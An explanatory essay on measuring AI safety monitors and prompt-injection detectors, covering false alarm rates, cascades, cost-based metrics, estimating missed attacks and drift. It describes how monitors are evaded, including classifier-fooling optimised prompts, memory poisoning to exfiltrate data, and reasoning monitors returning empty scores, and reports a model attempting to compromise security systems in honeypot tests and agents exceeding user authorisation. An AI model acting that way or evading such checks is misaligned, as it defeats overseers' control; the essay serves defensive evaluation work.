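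Raising the threshold does little to help. In one version of the detector, about a third of the hard benign prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1, well within the range of real attacks. After the developers added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data, the detector flagged 0.1% of the purpose-written prompts, down from 48%. It still flagged 31% of those from public collections, so an operator who tested only on purpose-written prompts would have missed the remaining problem.

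*PIDS-Bench* warns that these rates come from a stress test and do not predict the rate in deployment. An operator can still use them, given an estimate of how common such messages are. If they made up 5% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate would be

0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 31% ≈ 2.7%.

That is more than double the rate on ordinary prompts, and over half of the false alarms would come from this 5% of traffic. A shop's support assistant may receive few such messages, but a chatbot that teaches security would receive them constantly.

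A detector may flag harmless text that doesn't resemble an attack if the text's form differs from what the developers expected. Liu found that ProtectAI v2, an open injection detector, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. It flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench, although these outputs contained no instructions.

Developers sometimes measure the false positive rate on the wrong cases. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for attacks in which someone plants false entries in an agent's memory to make it send data out. The original false positive rate came from sessions where the attacker had poisoned the memory but the agent had not leaked anything. In a follow-up test on 4,160 ordinary sessions, with memories such as meeting times and project deadlines, the detector flagged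 41.2%. It flagged every session in which the agent looked something up in memory and then sent a message, such as recalling a deadline and emailing the team. The 41.2% is therefore specific to the test's mix of sessions, and an operator would have to find out how often its own agents send a message after a memory lookup.

### Many checks in one session

An agent can make dozens of tool calls in one session, and the monitor can raise a false alarm on each one. If each harmless call independently triggers a false alarm with probability f, a harmless session of n calls has at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

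| False positive rate per call | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 0.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 55.1% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |

At a false positive rate of 1% per call, the monitor interrupts about 39% of harmless 50-call sessions. To interrupt only 1% of them, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.02% per call.

False alarms tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the formula usually overestimates how many sessions will have one. For PIGuard in AgentDojo, it predicts that false alarms would stop about 71% of tasks, but Liu measured 59.8%. ProtectAI v2 flagged almost the same share of outputs but would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. This suggests that its errors were less clustered, although part of the difference may be chance.

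### What refusal rates show

Live traffic, unlike a benchmark, has no labels showing which cases are harmless, so developers tend to report how much of it a monitor flags or refuses. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported refusal rates for the first generation of the monitors that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks about weapons. Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, trained to block only chemical-weapons content, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so given sampling error alone, the true increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

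Cunningham and colleagues tested the successor in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, meaning that it scored real traffic but its decisions did not affect users. It would have refused 0.05% of queries.

These figures are not false positive rates, because some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon. They do limit the false positive rate. If F is the flag rate, then

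F = b × d + (1 − b) × f,

and since d lies between 0 and 1, f must lie between (F − b) ÷ (1 − b) and F ÷ (1 − b), or between 0 and the upper limit if the lower one is negative. For the successor, F is 0.05%. If attacks are rare, its false positive rate is at most very slightly above 0.05% and could be zero. For the prototype, even if 1% of the traffic had been attacks, the false positive rate would have been at least 43%. A high flag rate is therefore clear evidence of false alarms, while a low one leaves open how many of the alarms are real.

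Precision can't exceed b ÷ F, because there can't be more real alarms than attacks. If ten queries in a million were attacks, at most 2% of the successor's refusals would be correct. If 1,000 in a million were attacks, all the refusals could be correct, but the monitor would then catch only half the attacks.

The limits also apply only to the traffic as a whole. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. If these questions made up 1% of traffic and were the only ones flagged, an overall flag rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of them were flagged.

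Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% and the earlier 0.38% measure different things, although they present the change as a large improvement. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, counted by conversation, so it leaves out flags on requests the model would have refused anyway. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the monitor would refuse. In their own comparison, their version of the last-generation system refuses 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. Two intermediate designs refuse even less than the production system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The production system's clearer advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the compute of the first of these designs.

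### Checking alarms twice

The production system uses so little compute because it works in two stages, called a cascade. A small classifier called a probe reads the protected model's internal signals during every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier that uses more compute also examines the exchange, and the system decides based on a weighted combination of the two scores. In the shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

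Per million queries, that means 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. A monitor that refused 5.5% of all queries would be unusable, but a false alarm at the first stage uses only some computing time. The developer can therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks. Attacks are also less rare among the queries that reach the second stage, which makes them easier to identify reliably. If 1,000 of the million queries were attacks and the probe escalated them all, attacks would make up 1.8% of the second stage's traffic, compared with 0.1% of all queries.

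Suppose a second check reviews every alarm from the monitor with 95% detection and a 1% false positive rate, and that this check has the same rates and makes independent errors. With 1,000 attacks per million messages, both checks would flag about 902 attacks and 100 harmless messages. Precision would rise from 8.7% to 90%, while detection would fall from 95% to about 90%.

Real checks share some errors, since a harmless question that resembles an attack may trigger both stages. A second stage is most useful when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. They suggest this is why combining the probe with a classifier works well.

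Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows more plainly how reducing false positives can increase misses. Claude Code is a coding agent, and auto mode replaces the user's approval of risky commands with a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a quick yes-or-no check, and the second reasons at length only about what the first flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the reported false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few actions, the true miss rate could be between just under 10% and about 30%. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

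### What false alarms cost

If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% per call would affect 18% of sessions with 50 calls. Anthropic acknowledges that this would be a serious problem if each false alarm ended the session. In auto mode, the agent instead receives the reason for the block and can try another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. Auto mode returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

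Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included at least one block. This is a flag rate by session, and a monitor that blocked only harmless actions could produce the same figure. The article nevertheless offers it as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks".

Suppose a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm. In the example with 1,000 attacks per million messages, a 1% false positive rate means about 910 hours of review, or nearly an hour for each attack found. A 0.05% rate means about 120 hours. With only ten attacks per million messages, the 0.05% rate means about 42 hours, or four and a half hours per attack found.

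Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also stop taking any alarm seriously, which is known as alarm fatigue. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the 2000 journal version of his paper, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he drew on research in power stations, paper mills and large ships. That research suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false. He also repeats old advice to burglars to tamper with an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

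Ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, but acting on every one is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this dilemma by proposing "waiting-time policies", or rules for when to respond.

Anthropic has since run an experiment on a closely related kind of fatigue. Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each risky command, and users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

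The decline fits alarm fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage anything of theirs. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but the article, which announces auto mode as the new default, gives no false positive rate alongside that figure.

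## Can the two error rates be reduced to one number?

An operator can combine the detection rate and the false positive rate into one number, but must first decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. In most of the usual summaries, that choice is implicit. Reporting only one of the rates doesn't solve the problem. The abstract of *PVDetector*, for example, gives a false negative rate below 1% but no false positive rate.

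Two hypothetical detectors show how much the choice of summary matters. Detector A catches 99% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless messages. Detector B catches 80% of attacks and flags 0.1% of harmless messages. They could be two products, or the same monitor set to a low threshold (A) and a high one (B).

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the share of all messages that a monitor classifies correctly. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate,

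accuracy = b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − f).

The support assistant's monitor inspected 10,000 messages, caught 90 of the 100 attacks and raised 99 false alarms, so its accuracy is 98.91%. A monitor that never raises an alarm is useless, but its accuracy is 99% because it classifies all 9,900 harmless messages correctly. It scores higher because accuracy gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, and the support assistant's monitor avoids 90 misses but adds 99 false alarms. In general, a monitor is more accurate than one that never raises an alarm only if more than half of its alarms are real.

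If a test set consists mostly of attacks, a monitor can achieve high accuracy by flagging everything. One test set in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* has 109 attacks and 40 harmless prompts, so a monitor that flagged every prompt would be 73% accurate. The five detectors that relied mainly on word frequencies were less accurate, scoring between 60% and 70%.

F1 combines precision and the detection rate:

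F1 = 2 × precision × d ÷ (precision + d) = 2 × real alarms ÷ (2 × real alarms + false alarms + misses).

A monitor that never raises an alarm has an F1 of 0, while the support assistant's monitor scores 0.62. The formula leaves out harmless messages that the monitor correctly passes, so a large volume of easy traffic can't raise the score. But F1 still depends on the base rate, because more harmless traffic brings more false alarms.

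| | A, half attacks | B, half attacks | A, 1 attack in 1,000 | B, 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.57 |

Detector A has the higher F1 when half the messages are attacks, but B overtakes it once there are about five harmless messages per attack and leads by a wide margin when attacks are rare. Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, as three of the four test sets in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* do. Ranking by F1 on such a benchmark favours detectors like A, which in live traffic could produce about 50 false alarms for every attack they catch.

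### The area under the ROC curve

Unlike accuracy and F1, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on the base rate. But Gu, Fogla and colleagues (2006) object in *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* that the area covers every possible threshold, while an operator runs a monitor at only one.

This matters most when the operator can tolerate few false alarms. False positive rates from 0 to 1% take up a hundredth of the graph's width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and every attack from there on, has an AUROC of 0.99. Another detector scores half of the attacks above every harmless message and scores the other half no differently from harmless messages. Its AUROC is 0.75, but at a false positive rate of 0.5% it catches half of the attacks, while the first detector catches none.

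*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* found similar reversals among real detectors. It compared 16 detectors, trained on 694 prompts, on one test set from the same sources as the training data and three from other sources. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three ways of splitting the training data. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding attacks and one for finding harmless prompts.

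| Test set | Detector | Macro-F1 | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | Word frequencies | 0.60 | 0.90 | 27.6% |
| Same sources as training | Semantic gate | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.0% |
| Other sources, harmful requests | DeBERTa | 0.75 | 0.85 | 33.7% |
| Other sources, harmful requests | RoBERTa with rules | 0.75 | 0.87 | 45.6% |
| Other sources, injections | Semantic classifier with rules | 0.73 | 0.80 | 6.3% |
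| Other sources, injections | RoBERTa with rules | 0.64 | 0.81 | 11.8% |

DeBERTa and RoBERTa are language models that the researchers trained as detectors. The rules look for signs such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The semantic gate scores prompts by meaning and passes uncertain ones to another classifier. It scores higher than the simple word-frequency detector on macro-F1 and AUROC, but it caught no attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

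That test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2.5%, and the figures at 1% depend heavily on one or two prompts. But the gate also caught nothing at 1% on the other three sets, the largest of which has 1,993 harmless prompts, so chance doesn't explain this. The result for injections from other sources is also fairly reliable. RoBERTa with rules caught nearly twice as many attacks as the detector with the highest macro-F1, and both results varied by less than one percentage point across the three splits.

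The paper suggests that the detectors are poorly calibrated, meaning that their scores don't match the real probability of an attack, and that this explains much of the gap. It recommends temperature scaling, a standard way to rescale a detector's scores. This can help an operator choose a threshold in advance, but it can't improve the detection rates in the last column of the table. Those rates come from the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, and temperature scaling doesn't change the order within one detector. The problem must be that some harmless prompts outscore most of the attacks.

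### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

A simple remedy is to report the detection rate at the false positive rate the operator can tolerate. This measures the part of the curve the operator will use, and it doesn't require a base rate or a weight for misses. Someone still has to choose the false positive rate, and the right choice depends on the amount of traffic and what happens after an alarm.

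A and B can't be compared in this way from their published rates alone, because A flags 5% of harmless messages and B flags 0.1%. The operator would have to raise A's threshold until A also flagged 0.1%. A might then catch more than 80% of attacks or far fewer.

The result also depends on the harmless messages used to set the threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* tested LLM Guard, a security toolkit whose injection scanner uses ProtectAI v2. At a 5% false positive rate, LLM Guard caught 33.3% of attacks in a standard injection benchmark, but only 0.3% in a set whose harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words. The two sets also contained different attacks, but in the second, the threshold had to be high enough to let 95% of the harmless prompts through, and very few attacks scored above it.

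Low false positive rates also need large test sets. At 0.1%, even 1,000 harmless messages contain only one false alarm on average.

### Expected cost

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, developed a method they had first published in 2001, which makes the price of a miss explicit. Let k be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. If the operator acts on every alarm and correct decisions cost nothing, then

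expected cost per message = (1 − b) × f + k × b × (1 − d),

measured in false alarms. With one attack per 1,000 messages, a million messages cost 49,950 + 10k under A and 999 + 200k under B. A is cheaper only if k is above about 258. If a false alarm takes five minutes to review, A is worth choosing only if one missed attack does more harm than about 21 hours of review.

The break-even value of k is the extra false positives divided by the extra detections, multiplied by the number of harmless messages per attack:

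k = (0.05 − 0.001) ÷ (0.99 − 0.80) × (1 − b) ÷ b = 0.258 × (1 − b) ÷ b.

It is about 26 when one message in 100 is an attack, and about 26,000 when one in 100,000 is.

Ulvila and Gaffney's full method lets the operator ignore an alarm, or respond without one, whenever that is cheaper. The best policy for A and B with one attack in 1,000 messages would then be:

| Cost of one miss, in false alarms | Cheapest policy |
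|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Ignore all alarms |
| 1.25 to 258 | Use B |
| 258 to about 95,000 | Use A |
| Above about 95,000 | Treat every message as an attack |

Ulvila and Gaffney applied the method to a 1998 test conducted for DARPA, a US defence research agency, which simulated a day of network traffic at an air base. The traffic included 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. When a miss cost 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best setting for a detector similar to one from Columbia University caught 72% of intrusions with a false positive rate of 0.015%. The expected cost per session was 0.009 times the cost of one false alarm.

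They then added a second detector, similar to one called EMERALD. Responding to an alarm from either detector reduced the expected cost to about 0.005, because the second caught some of the intrusions that the first missed. But a buyer choosing by score would have rejected the second detector, because it was worse than the first at every false positive rate and any sensible score would rank it lower. The calculation assumes that the detectors make independent errors. The reduction would be smaller if they tended to miss the same attacks, and scoring each detector separately doesn't measure that overlap.

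The formula also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are. Gu and colleagues criticise this assumption, which matters in practice because of alarm fatigue. When one message in 1,000 is an attack, only about 2% of A's alarms are real. If tired reviewers dismissed a fifth of the real alarms, A would stop only 79% of attacks, fewer than B detects, and would still produce 50 times as many false alarms as B.

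The main difficulty is finding values for k and b. The cost of a false alarm includes the reviewer's time and the disruption to users while someone investigates. The cost of a miss includes the damage done before anyone notices and the cost of restoring the system. Ulvila and Gaffney note that companies are reluctant to share such figures, and recommend that each organisation estimate its own instead of relying on industry surveys. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) models computing resources, labour and attacks in dollars. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but somebody still has to estimate what an attack would cost.

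Gu and colleagues also complain that the expected cost sometimes doesn't depend on the detector. Suppose one event in 100,000 is an intrusion, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If k is below about 111, the best policy is to ignore the alarms, and the expected cost is the same as having no detector. This seems to be a correct result rather than a fault in the method, because a detector is worth nothing to an operator if acting on its alarms would raise the expected cost. The real problem is that an operator who can't tell whether k is 50 or 500 can't tell whether the detector is worth having.

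### Intrusion detection capability

Gu and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no costs. They start with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Before the monitor gives its verdict, the uncertainty about whether a message is an attack is

H(X) = −b × log b − (1 − b) × log(1 − b).

Learning whether the monitor raised an alarm reduces the uncertainty to H(X|Y), the average of what remains after an alarm and after no alarm. Intrusion detection capability is the fraction removed:

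capability = (H(X) − H(X|Y)) ÷ H(X).

Capability is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose alarms carry no information. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, the initial uncertainty about whether a message is an attack, H(X), is 0.0114 bits per message, using base-2 logarithms. Detector A leaves 0.0072 bits of uncertainty and detector B leaves 0.0045, so their capabilities are 0.37 and 0.60. If half the messages are attacks, A's capability is 0.82 and B's is 0.60.

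When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms usually raises capability more than reducing misses. In an example from Gu and colleagues, one event in 100,000 is an intrusion, and a detector with a 10% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate has a capability of 0.14. Cutting the miss rate to 1% raises it to 0.18, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises it to 0.31.

Gu and colleagues call capability objective because nobody has to choose a cost ratio. It still needs a base rate, which they take from the test data, so whoever assembles the test set influences the score. The ranking of A and B by capability reverses when attacks make up about 9% of messages, while their ranking by F1 reverses at about 17%. At a base rate of 10%, A therefore scores higher on capability and B scores higher on F1.

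The measure also contains a cost ratio. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) proved in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that choosing the threshold with the highest capability is the same as minimising an expected cost. The cost of each outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability given the monitor's verdict, so less probable outcomes have higher costs. On the DARPA data, at the best threshold, the cost is 15.5 bits for a missed intrusion, 2.8 for a detected one, 0.22 for a false alarm and almost zero for a correctly passed session. A miss therefore adds 12.7 bits compared with a detection, and a false alarm adds 0.22 compared with a correct pass, a ratio of about 59.

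That ratio depends only on the error rates and the base rate, so it would be the same for an assistant that can transfer money and one that can only give opening hours. Capability is higher for B when one message in 1,000 is an attack. But if a miss did as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the total harm over a million messages would equal about 60,000 false alarms under A and 201,000 under B.

### When the base rate or the costs are uncertain

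An operator may know enough to choose between A and B without knowing k precisely. If a miss is clearly as bad as thousands of false alarms, the choice is the same whether the break-even value is 200 or 300. The base rate is harder to deal with, because attackers can change it by attacking more often. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that attackers may also find new ways to avoid detection or send harmless traffic designed to set off alarms.

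They propose setting a range for each of these quantities and judging a detector by its highest expected loss within those ranges. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The table shows the expected loss per million messages, measured in false alarms, when only the base rate changes.

| Attacks per million messages | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50,095 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 50,950 | 20,999 |
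| 10,000 | 59,500 | 200,990 |

If the operator expects 1,000 attacks, B has the lower expected loss. If attackers could raise the number to 10,000, A has the lower worst-case loss. But while the number stays at 1,000, choosing A adds a loss equivalent to about 30,000 false alarms per million messages. The choice also depends on the limits of the range of attack numbers, which the operator again has to estimate.

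Cárdenas and colleagues also suggest that operators who don't want to commit to one base rate plot the detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate. At an attack rate of one in 100, A's precision would be 17% and B's would be 89%. At one in 1,000, they would be 1.9% and 44%, and at one in 10,000, 0.2% and 7%. The graph doesn't rank the two detectors, because A has the higher detection rate and B has the higher precision at every base rate.

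## How are missed attacks estimated in a live system?

Operators review flagged messages but rarely unflagged ones, so in a live system they can observe precision but not the detection rate. Suppose the support assistant receives one million messages in a month. The monitor flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 600 are attacks, so precision is 60%. The detection rate is 600 ÷ (600 + missed attacks), and any missed attacks are among the other 999,000 messages. An operator who counted only confirmed attacks would get 600 ÷ 600, a detection rate of 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because it arises when doctors verify a diagnosis only in patients who test positive.

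An operator can estimate how many attacks the monitor missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages, planting test attacks, or comparing the monitor's alarms with outside reports.

### Random review and the rule of three

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages and find no attacks. If a share p of the unflagged messages were attacks, the chance of finding none among n messages would be (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n checks without a find, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For these 3,000 messages, the limit is about 0.1%.

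Here the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, and 0.1% of 999,000 is 999. The month's traffic could therefore contain up to 999 missed attacks, and the detection rate could be anywhere from 38% to 100%. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Unflagged messages reviewed, no attacks found | Upper limit on missed attacks | Lower limit on detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 999 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 67% |
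| 30,000 | 100 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 95% |

To show a detection rate of at least 90%, reviewers would have to check about 45,000 messages without finding a missed attack, which would take 3,750 hours at five minutes per message. The monitor would also have to be much better than 90% to have a good chance of passing this test. If it caught exactly 90% of attacks, a sample of 45,000 would contain three missed attacks on average, and reviewers would find none only 5% of the time. At 99%, they would find none about 76% of the time.

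Finding a single attack changes the estimate greatly. One missed attack in 3,000 messages suggests about 333 in the whole month, which gives a detection rate of 64%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 99%.

All of these numbers depend on reviewers making no mistakes. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the attacks they read, the limit after 3,000 clean messages rises from 999 misses to about 1,250. They may well overlook some, since the attacks that get past a monitor are probably the subtler ones. False alarms distort the estimate even more. A reviewer who wrongly calls one harmless message in 1,000 an attack would report about three attacks in the sample, which would scale up to about 1,000 missed attacks that never happened. A second reviewer should therefore check every reported attack.

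Reviewers can usually find more misses per hour by reading messages that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 9,000 unflagged messages scored in that range, and reviewers read 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the remaining 990,000. If they find 15 attacks near the threshold, they would estimate 90 misses in that range. Even if they find none among the lower-scoring messages, that group could still contain up to 1,980 misses, about twice as many as before, because they read half as many of those messages.

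Some attacks score far below a classifier's threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, collected 22 prompts optimised to fool a DeBERTa-based classifier. Those that reached the classifier intact scored about 0.01 on average, against a threshold of 0.5, so reviewers who read only near-threshold messages would have missed them.

### Asking a second model

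A second model can also help choose which unflagged messages people read. Leong calls this model a canary, although in security the word usually means a planted fake secret. Leong's canary scores the same messages as the primary monitor, and a large disagreement between the two raises an alarm.

Leong tested this on 49 optimised prompts that the DeBERTa classifier had rated safe. The rating from Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm on 37 of them (75.5%). When Leong replaced the optimised text with random text of the same length, the alarm rate was 12.2%, so random text alone does not explain the canary's alarms. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, rated 41 of the 49 prompts as harmful, along with 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

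At those rates, GPT-4o-mini would raise about 7,000 false alarms on the support assistant's 999,000 unflagged messages. If those messages included 200 missed attacks, it would flag about 167 of them. Reviewers reading the flagged messages would find one attack in every 43, compared with one in 5,000 in a random sample. The attacks they found would give a minimum number of misses but no maximum, because some attacks get past both models. The rates may also be much worse for attacks that nobody optimised against a particular classifier.

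Leong's case study shows how easily such a result can mislead. It used 150 harmless queries and 50 attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the primary monitor and GPT-4.1 as the canary. The canary raised no false alarms and caught one of the 50 attacks. This 2% detection rate is low because the primary monitor had already recognised the attacks as harmful. The two models gave the attacks average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, so there was almost no disagreement to detect. The detection rate for a canary of this kind should be calculated only over the attacks that the primary monitor misses, and this case study had hardly any.

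The zero false alarms are also weak evidence. By the rule of three, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 2%, and Leong's slightly different calculation gives an upper limit of 2.5%.

### Planted test attacks

If the company plants 200 attacks in the assistant's traffic and the monitor flags 180, the detection rate on planted attacks is 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 85% to 94%. This estimate is far more precise than one from any random review the company could afford. Dividing the 600 confirmed attacks by 0.9 gives an estimate of 667 real attacks in the month, 67 of which the monitor missed.

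The estimate holds only if the monitor catches real and planted attacks equally often. If it caught only 40% of the real ones, there would have been 1,500 attacks and 900 misses. A random review of 3,000 messages would have had about a 7% chance of finding none of those misses. Planted attacks therefore need to be replaced often, ideally with copies of attacks that have recently got past some monitor. The company must also run them against a copy of the assistant's tools, so that a missed attack can't trigger a real refund, and exclude them from the ordinary counts. Planted secrets test for leaks in much the same way.

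Planted attacks are best at revealing that a monitor has stopped working. Leong found an example in monitors built from reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. If the operator sets the output limit too low, the model uses all of it on reasoning and returns an empty answer. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments), o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts.

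For o3, half of the answers to harmless prompts were valid at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with optimised text attached needed a limit of 117 to reach the same proportion. At some limit between these, the monitor would score most ordinary messages correctly and return nothing for most of the attacks. The harmful prompts also differed in length and content, so harmfulness itself may not be the cause of the difference. Leong's software at first recorded empty answers as the highest risk score. Software that recorded them as safe would have let every such message through without warning, and a few planted attacks would have revealed this on the first day.

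OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes staged "honeypot" tests of a model's own behaviour. Agents faced very hard or impossible hacking exercises and could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

These figures are not detection rates, but the same tests can also score a monitor, because each attempt by Sol is a known case that the monitor should flag. Astra made no such attempts in its tests, so they can't be used to measure the monitor's detection rate. Clean tests also don't prove that the model will never misbehave. After 100 clean tests, the rule of three still allows a misbehavior rate of up to 3% in the same conditions.

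### Reports from outside

Customers, researchers and other companies sometimes report attacks to the operator, which can check how many its monitor had flagged. Suppose the monitor flagged 600 attacks in a month, including 15 of the 20 that outsiders reported. The detection rate on reported attacks is 75%, which suggests 600 ÷ 0.75 = 800 attacks in total and 200 misses. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With only 20 reports, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%.

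The calculation assumes that reports are independent of alarms, which is rarely true. If the monitor blocks an attack, customers have no harm to report, so most reports will concern missed attacks and the estimated detection rate will be too low. The estimate can also be too high, because both the monitor and the people affected may miss quiet attacks. Outside reports are therefore better for discovering kinds of attack that the operator never thought to test than for calculating a rate.

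### Guarantees that depend on stable traffic

Each of these estimates describes one period. A monitor's error rates can change when attackers adopt new methods, customers start asking about new products, or the operator updates the model. This change is known as drift.

One family of methods sets the threshold so that an error rate stays below a chosen limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that scores a language model's output step by step and raises an alarm when the estimated probability that it is safe falls below the threshold. They define two risks for a whole output:

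- false alarm risk: the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step, given that the output is safe
- missed detection risk: the probability that the monitor never raises an alarm, given that the output is unsafe.

The missed detection risk is the false negative rate, with a whole output as the unit of count. To limit it, the operator needs n unsafe outputs with known labels. The operator then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

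(misses among the n outputs + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit.

With 99 unsafe outputs and a 5% limit on missed detections, the threshold may miss at most four of them. With fewer than 19 unsafe outputs, no threshold qualifies, not even one that flags everything. The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of labelled outputs. Schirmer and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds for all but a chosen share of those sets. It needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. They know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a limit on missed detections.

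Both versions require the labelled outputs and the future traffic to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in random order. This assumption fails if the traffic drifts, or if the labelled outputs were unrepresentative from the start. For example, the support company has 600 confirmed attacks, but the existing monitor caught all of them. A threshold chosen on these would limit misses only among the kinds of attack that the monitor already catches.

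A guarantee on one risk doesn't make the monitor useful. In the experiments, keeping missed detections low produced many false alarms, and the trade-off depended on the quality of the scores. When Llama Guard scored conversations from people trying to provoke harmful answers, the detection rate stayed below 80% even at generous false alarm limits. The rate was close to 100% on another set of harmful outputs, with a scorer that had trained on similar material.

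### Noticing that performance has changed

The simplest way to look for drift is to repeat a statistical test every day, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each test. Sequential methods limit that chance over the entire monitoring period.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a sequential method with a cheap source of labels. People label a few cases at each step, and a model labels many more. The estimated error rate is

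model's estimate on the unchecked cases + (people's estimate − model's estimate on the checked cases).

Suppose a model judge finds monitor errors in 3.0% of 15,000 messages. In a separate sample of 1,000, people find errors in 1.2% and the judge finds them in 2.6%. The judge overstates the rate by about 1.4 percentage points, so subtracting this from 3.0% gives a corrected estimate of 1.6%. The method raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit on the average error rate since deployment exceeds the upper limit on the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

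Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 model labels per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the true average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, a delay of about 220 steps, compared with about 250 using human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model and a further adjustment to how much the method relied on it, the alarm came at about step 450.

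The method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and Zhang and colleagues set that limit at 25% in most of their experiments. The human labels at each step must come from a random sample of current traffic, but the labelling model doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor one only delays the alarm. The method doesn't guarantee how long that delay will be, so an operator can't conclude from the absence of an alarm that performance is still good.

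Long quiet periods lengthen the delay because the method tracks an average over the whole deployment. If the error rate jumps and stays high after 200 quiet steps, and the average takes 80 more steps to pass the limit, the same jump after 2,000 quiet steps would take 800.

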